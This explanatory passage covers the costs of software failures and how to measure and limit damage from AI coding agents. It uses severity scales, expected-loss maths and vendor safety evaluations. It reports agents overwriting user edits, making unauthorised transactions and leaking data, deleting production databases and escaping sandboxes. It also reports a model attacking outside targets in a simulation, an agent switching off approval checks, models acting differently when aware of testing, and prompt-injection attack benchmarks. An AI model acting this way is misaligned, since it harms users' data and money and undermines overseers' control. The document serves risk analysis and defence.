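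The explanation for the FAA's failure changed even more. On 13 November, problems spread across 17 of the agency's 22 centres for controlling flights between airports, and the government halted departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m. (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The first reports blamed a network update that had caused a reboot and a crash (CBS News, 2026, *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*).

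By the end of the month, L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blamed two incompatible types of router and a recent change from copper to fibre-optic cable. A day later, the head of the FAA told Congress that the preliminary cause was a "bad installation", according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). A fault in the fibre line prevented a new router from configuring itself, and the router flooded the network with messages. Hewlett Packard Enterprise said that the device, which it made, wasn't a router and had worked as configured, The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports.

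These explanations may all describe parts of the same chain of events, but different companies are at fault in each, and each company has a reason to prefer its own version. The scale is clearer. Equipment at one remote site in Arkansas disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days.

AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA's outage, in which the agency's internal network for classified messages had problems for three days. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton attributed the problems to patches for PHP, a programming language that many websites use, after which some systems did "not come back up" as expected (Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). AI had recently helped find serious PHP vulnerabilities, as Grantham-Philips and colleagues report, and organisations were hurrying to fix them before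 attackers could exploit them.

Each step in this link is uncertain. The NSA described the work as scheduled routine maintenance. Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that, on the second day of the outage, it was still unclear whether AI or a person had found the particular vulnerability. Even if AI found it, a hurried patch that breaks a system isn't an agent failure. Judging whether AI did harm overall would also require estimating the attacks that the patches prevented.

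Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, expects many more outages of this kind as agents find vulnerabilities and companies rush to patch them. The forecast is reasonable, but the November cluster is weak evidence for it because only one of the seven outages has a reported connection to such patches. Microsoft denied that AI or agents caused its outage.

### What poor software costs in total

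Two estimates of what poor software costs the US economy each year differ by a factor of about 40. A 2002 study for the US standards agency NIST put the cost of inadequate software testing at $59.5 billion, or about 0.6% of national output. In 2022, the Consortium for Information & Software Quality (CISQ), an industry group, put the cost of poor software quality at $2.41 trillion, or more than 9% of output.

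The NIST study surveyed software developers and users in car and aircraft manufacturing and in financial services. It estimated costs of $1.8 billion for the manufacturers and $3.3 billion for financial services, then scaled these figures up to $59.5 billion for the whole economy. More than nine tenths of the total therefore comes from industries that the study didn't survey. The study also estimated that feasible improvements in testing would save only $22.2 billion of the total, since finding and repairing some bugs is an unavoidable part of making software.

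CISQ's figure is much broader, covering cybercrime and the burden of old systems as well as failures in operation. The report largely combines other organisations' published estimates and adjusts them for growth, so errors in those estimates carry over into the total. Its sponsor, Synopsys, sold tools for finding software defects and stood to gain from a high figure.

It would take almost 450 losses a year the size of the $5.4 billion loss from the CrowdStrike outage to reach $2.41 trillion, which is a reason for caution about the larger total. Small, unreported failures might add up to that much, since millions of people lose time to faulty software every day. But nobody has measured most of those losses, and a survey that asks companies to estimate them can easily be wrong by a large factor.

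Another widely quoted figure comes from Tricentis, which sells software-testing tools. The company collected news reports of 606 software failures in 2017 and linked them to $1.7 trillion in assets. That is the value of the assets the failures affected, not the amount lost. A bank with $100 billion in assets may lose very little of that in a one-hour outage.

None of these three totals separates agent-written software from software written by people, and all of them predate the wide use of coding agents. They can't serve as a baseline for judging whether agents have made software failures more expensive.

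### Which routes are open to agents

An agent with permission to release software could easily repeat Knight's mistake. It might update seven servers, miss the eighth and report that it had updated them all. A separate check that every server runs the same version would catch the error, whether an agent or a technician made it. An agent could also add to the damage while trying to repair it, as Knight's staff did.

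Coding agents also run an obvious risk of reusing code outside the conditions it was built for, as happened on Ariane 5. An agent often starts from code already in the project, and the reasons for an old limit may not appear in the files. The tests may then pass because they cover only the old conditions.

Agents can make the kind of error behind MCAS because they often work from short instructions. If someone asks for an automatic payment system in two sentences, the agent has to decide what should happen when a bank sends contradictory data. If it chooses badly and writes tests to match its choice, the system will appear to work.

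Whether a software failure reaches the scale of CrowdStrike's depends mainly on how the company distributes its software. A faulty line of code reaches the same number of computers whether an agent or a person wrote it, and releasing it to a small group first limits the damage in both cases. Agents could still make such failures more frequent if they produce many more releases and companies check each one less carefully.

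A failure like Horizon's could arise wherever agents keep records about people. Suppose an agent that reconciles a shop's accounts occasionally enters a refund twice. Its report may show everything balancing except one employee's till, and the manager may suspect the employee rather than the software. The employee's best protection would be a record of the original transactions that the agent can't alter.

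Coding agents have less opportunity to cause physical harm for now, because makers of aircraft and medical machines must satisfy regulators before their software goes into use, even if an agent wrote it. But this protection depends on what the reviewers examine, and the Therac-25 went into use with a safety analysis that ignored its software. Removing an independent safety device because an agent has a good record would repeat the mistake of the Therac-25's manufacturer.

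Coding agents could also cause widespread failures in a way not seen in the older cases. The computers in the CrowdStrike outage crashed because they all ran the same file, but agents can make the same mistake in separately written programs, as they did when researchers repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment. If such a mistake appeared in thousands of products, each company would have to find and repair its own version, because there would be no single file to withdraw.

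## Combining how often failures happen with how bad they are

In an error rate, a wrong refund and a wiped customer database each count as one failure. Anyone deciding what to let an agent do also needs to know how much harm each kind of failure does, because a few rare failures can account for most of the total harm.

### Severity categories in aviation and in agent research

In aviation, the more harm a failure can do, the less often it may happen. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for large aircraft sorts failures into five categories:

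| Category | Typical effect | Allowed chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

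The limits apply to each kind of failure separately, and the one for minor failures is only a rough guide. Each step up in severity makes the limit about a hundred times stricter. If the limits were meant to allow the same expected harm in every category, they would imply that a catastrophic failure is a million times worse than a minor one.

Research on agents uses a much narrower range of severity weights. In the Princeton safety score, Rabanser and colleagues weight low-severity violations at 0.25, medium ones at 0.5 and high ones at 1, so the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. They give incorrect financial transactions as an example of high severity, so a wrong refund can count as much as an action that bankrupts the company.

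This hardly matters on their benchmark, where all the bookings are simulated, but it would matter if a company used the score to choose between two agents. Suppose one agent commits a minor violation in 1% of tasks, and the other destroys the company in 0.1% of tasks. The first scores 0.9975 and the second scores 0.999, so the second looks safer.

Setting separate limits for each category, as aviation does, avoids this problem because good behaviour in small matters can't make up for a catastrophe. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), by the same researchers, recommends that companies set reliability thresholds an agent must meet before it leaves sandboxed testing. The thresholds would be higher for an agent that handles customers' payments than for an internal research assistant.

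### Expected loss

The expected loss from a kind of failure is its frequency multiplied by its cost. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 errors a year that cost $100 each, and also have one chance in 1,000 each year of causing a $1 billion loss:

small errors: 1,000 × $100 = $100,000 a year

disaster: 1/1,000 × $1 billion = $1 million a year.

The disaster adds ten times as much to the expected annual cost as all the small errors together, but there is a 99.9% chance that it won't happen in a given year. An estimate based on a year without the disaster would be $100,000, when the true expected cost is $1.1 million. If the disaster did happen that year, the estimate would be about 900 times too high. Even ten years of records have a 99% chance of not including a disaster.

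Pooling records would help, since 1,000 similar companies could expect one such loss a year between them. The Princeton researchers propose a reporting system for agent failures modelled on the one in aviation, where staff can report incidents anonymously.

The company may have little reason to worry about the full $1 billion. If everything it owns is worth $50 million, it can't lose more than that, and its customers, lenders and insurers bear the rest. Its own expected loss from the disaster is only $50,000 a year, half of what it loses to small errors, so considering only its own losses, it would be right to work on the small errors first.

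### Heavy-tailed losses

Real losses come in many sizes. They are heavy-tailed if very large losses are rare but still make up much of the total. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an incident costs more than x is

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α.

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and α sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If α is above 1, the average loss is αm/(α − 1).

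With m at $1,000 and α at 1.1, half of all incidents cost less than about $1,900, but the average is $11,000. Only one incident in 2,000 costs more than $1 million, yet these incidents account for half of the expected cost. A record of 100 incidents has a 95% chance of including no incident that large, and the average cost in such records is about $5,500, half the true average.

The average is also very sensitive to α. Lowering α from 1.1 to 1.05 hardly changes the cost of a typical incident but raises the average to $21,000. When α is 1 or below, the formula has no finite average, although real losses always have an upper limit.

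Few reports of agent accidents give a cost, so any value of α for agents is largely a guess. A heavy tail is plausible, though, because most software bugs cost almost nothing, but one cost Knight Capital $460 million.

### Tests that count damaging actions

Since the largest losses are too rare to count, developers also test how often agents take the kinds of action that could cause them. OpenAI built one such test, which checks whether the model preserves a user's changes, after noticing that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's own edits during a run. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes how the company trained the model to avoid this. A simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model earned a reward if it didn't undo them.

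OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores for avoiding overwrites of 0.88 for GPT-5.5, 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.73 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. If these scores are shares of runs, Sol overwrote something in 17% of runs, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful and trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them, which may explain part of the difference. On a score that also requires doing the task correctly, GPT-5.5 and Sol both got 0.44. The test deliberately creates conflicts, so overwrites should be much rarer in ordinary work.

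OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a wider range of damage. OpenAI tested models in copies of email, sales and project management software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items, but each had a safe solution. OpenAI tested the models with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions about when to stop and ask the user for approval. Users get the policy by default.

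| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A few written instructions cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about 80% but did not change how often Astra disclosed data. The zeros for destructive actions are encouraging, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of runs. By the zero-failure bound, 300 clean runs would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%, and 3,000 with a rate of up to 0.1%.

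OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks, and a monitoring model graded each result from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor gave a 3 to Astra on 34 tasks, about one in 1,600, and to Sol on 73. At Astra's rate, a company whose agents did a million similar tasks a year would have about 630 such cases.

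OpenAI's scale has the same problem at the top as Princeton's. Level 4 is only for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, so a careless deletion gets a 3 at most, whether it destroys one forgotten folder or a company's whole database.

In Anthropic's controlled tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape from its sandbox than earlier models, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. The result is also relevant to ordinary users, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the publicly available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

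Counting sandbox escapes doesn't show how much harm each would do. In September, Anthropic reported that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside it, and rated the incident low severity. Using a password found in such a file to delete a database would be far worse, but also count as one escape.

### Outside tests and what simulations leave out

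Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran an outside benchmark of unsafe actions for the Astra card. The benchmark used 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, to make it steal or destroy data or move money. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one attack succeeds was 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% for Sol. These figures measure how well an agent resists attackers, rather than how often it causes damage when no one is attacking it.

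The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra without an attacker by giving it a hard cybersecurity challenge in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

OpenAI's own test of a similar temptation put an easier but forbidden target next to a very hard hacking problem. Astra never attacked the forbidden target, whereas Sol made a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs. A model can therefore have a rate of zero in one test and 12% in another that seems similar.

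All of these settings are partly artificial. In the institute's test, other language models made up the tools' responses, and Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the environment was fake, 12% overestimates how often it would attack real systems. Models can also be more careful than usual when they know they are being tested. In Anthropic's behavioural audits, such awareness affected a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

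An agent can cause damage because it mistakes real systems for simulated ones. In the four incidents mentioned earlier, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be offline simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the tests' internet connection to a configuration mistake.

OpenAI's replay of past tasks is more realistic, but it regenerates only the last turn of each conversation, so it can miss problems that build up over a long session. It also uses OpenAI's own internal work, and the company warns that the results are a poor direct measure of safety elsewhere. Most importantly, a simulation can show that an agent deleted a database, but not how much harm that would do, which depends on what a particular company kept in it and whether the backups worked.

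### Limiting the damage

A company that can't show that bad actions are rare enough can still limit the harm each one does. The table gives rough estimates of how five common limits would have changed the outcome when the agent at PocketOS deleted the live database.

| Limit | Effect on the deletion | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions: a token that can't delete storage | The hosting company refuses the command | None |
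| Separate backups: a daily copy in another account | The database goes, but the copy survives | Up to a day's data and some hours of downtime |
| Reversible operations: a 48-hour delay on deletions | Somebody cancels the deletion | Minutes or hours of downtime |
| Staged release: changes reach a few customers first | None, because the agent didn't release anything | Everything |
| Spending cap | None, because deleting data costs nothing | Everything |

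The last two limits apply to other kinds of accident. If the agent had instead released a program with a bug that erased customers' records, releasing it to 1% of customers first would have limited the loss to about 1% of the records. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of the affected computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A partial release limits the damage only if the fault appears during the wait.

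A spending cap limits losses when an agent can make purchases, place trades or rent computers. The cap has to cover all the agents together, because fifty agents with separate limits of $1,000 a day can still lose $50,000 a day.

Backups and delays don't help once an agent has sent private data to a stranger. The best protection is to use an agent that can't read the data or can't send anything out.

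These limits are also much easier to check than an agent's failure rate. Showing that agents wipe a database less than once in ten million tasks takes about 30 million tasks without a wipe. An engineer can check that a token can't delete storage by trying to delete a test volume with it. By the zero-failure bound, 59 successful test restores in a row are enough to show that backups fail to restore less than about 5% of the time.

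Suppose a company's agents wipe its live database once in ten years on average. This costs $2 million if there is no usable backup and $50,000 if there is one. Without backups, the expected loss is $200,000 a year. With backups that fail 5% of the time, it is

0.1 × (0.05 × $2 million + 0.95 × $50,000) = $14,750 a year.

The company could give its agents ten times as much work, at the same risk per task, and still have a lower expected loss than it had without backups.

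This calculation assumes that a single mistake can't delete both the database and the backup. At PocketOS, one command deleted both. A backup in a separate account helps only if the agent doesn't have that account's password.

### Speed, and limits that people switch off

One objection to limits is that they slow agents down, so people remove the limits. OpenAI first offered its cloud coding agent with no internet access, but users said they understood the risks and wanted to choose for themselves. They had a good reason, since an agent often needs to download a missing software component to finish its work. On a user's own computer, OpenAI's Codex by default can edit only the current project's files and has no network access, but users can lift both restrictions.

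*The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) describes several developers whose files GPT-5.6 Sol deleted, including one who lost a production database after the model ran destructive tests on its own initiative. In every reported case, the agent had full access and no sandbox. OpenAI's head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, acknowledged that the deletions happened in this mode, according to nocode.tech.

This fits what a sandbox is supposed to do, but it's weak evidence of how much difference a sandbox makes, because the share of all runs that had full access is unknown. If half had it, three deletions would all fall in that half by chance one time in eight.

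Agents can remove limits too. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, one user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests. Astra let the helper take every available action in three connected services and turned off the requirement to approve each action. A limit is therefore safer where the agent can't change it, such as in the database host's own settings.

How much a limit slows an agent depends on how often a person has to step in. If an agent takes 2,000 steps an hour, approving each one at five seconds a step would take almost three hours for every hour of its work. Few people would keep that up, and those who tried would probably stop reading what they approved. An access token with narrow permissions or a separate backup takes some work to set up, but then hardly slows the agent. A 48-hour delay on deletions means storing the data for two more days.

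A limit can look like a waste even when it is well worth its cost. Suppose the company facing a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $1 billion loss adds a check that removes 90% of that risk and costs $100,000 a year in lost time. The check reduces expected losses by $900,000 a year. But staff lose time to it every week, and in almost every year the company would have had no disaster without it, so a manager who judges by experience will eventually remove it.

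For much coding work, a company can avoid this trade-off by giving the agent full access to a disposable machine. The machine has a copy of the code but no passwords for other systems, and its only internet access is to an approved source of software components. The agent can then work without stopping for approval, and a bad command destroys at most a few hours of work. The company needs the slower checks only when the finished code leaves the machine.
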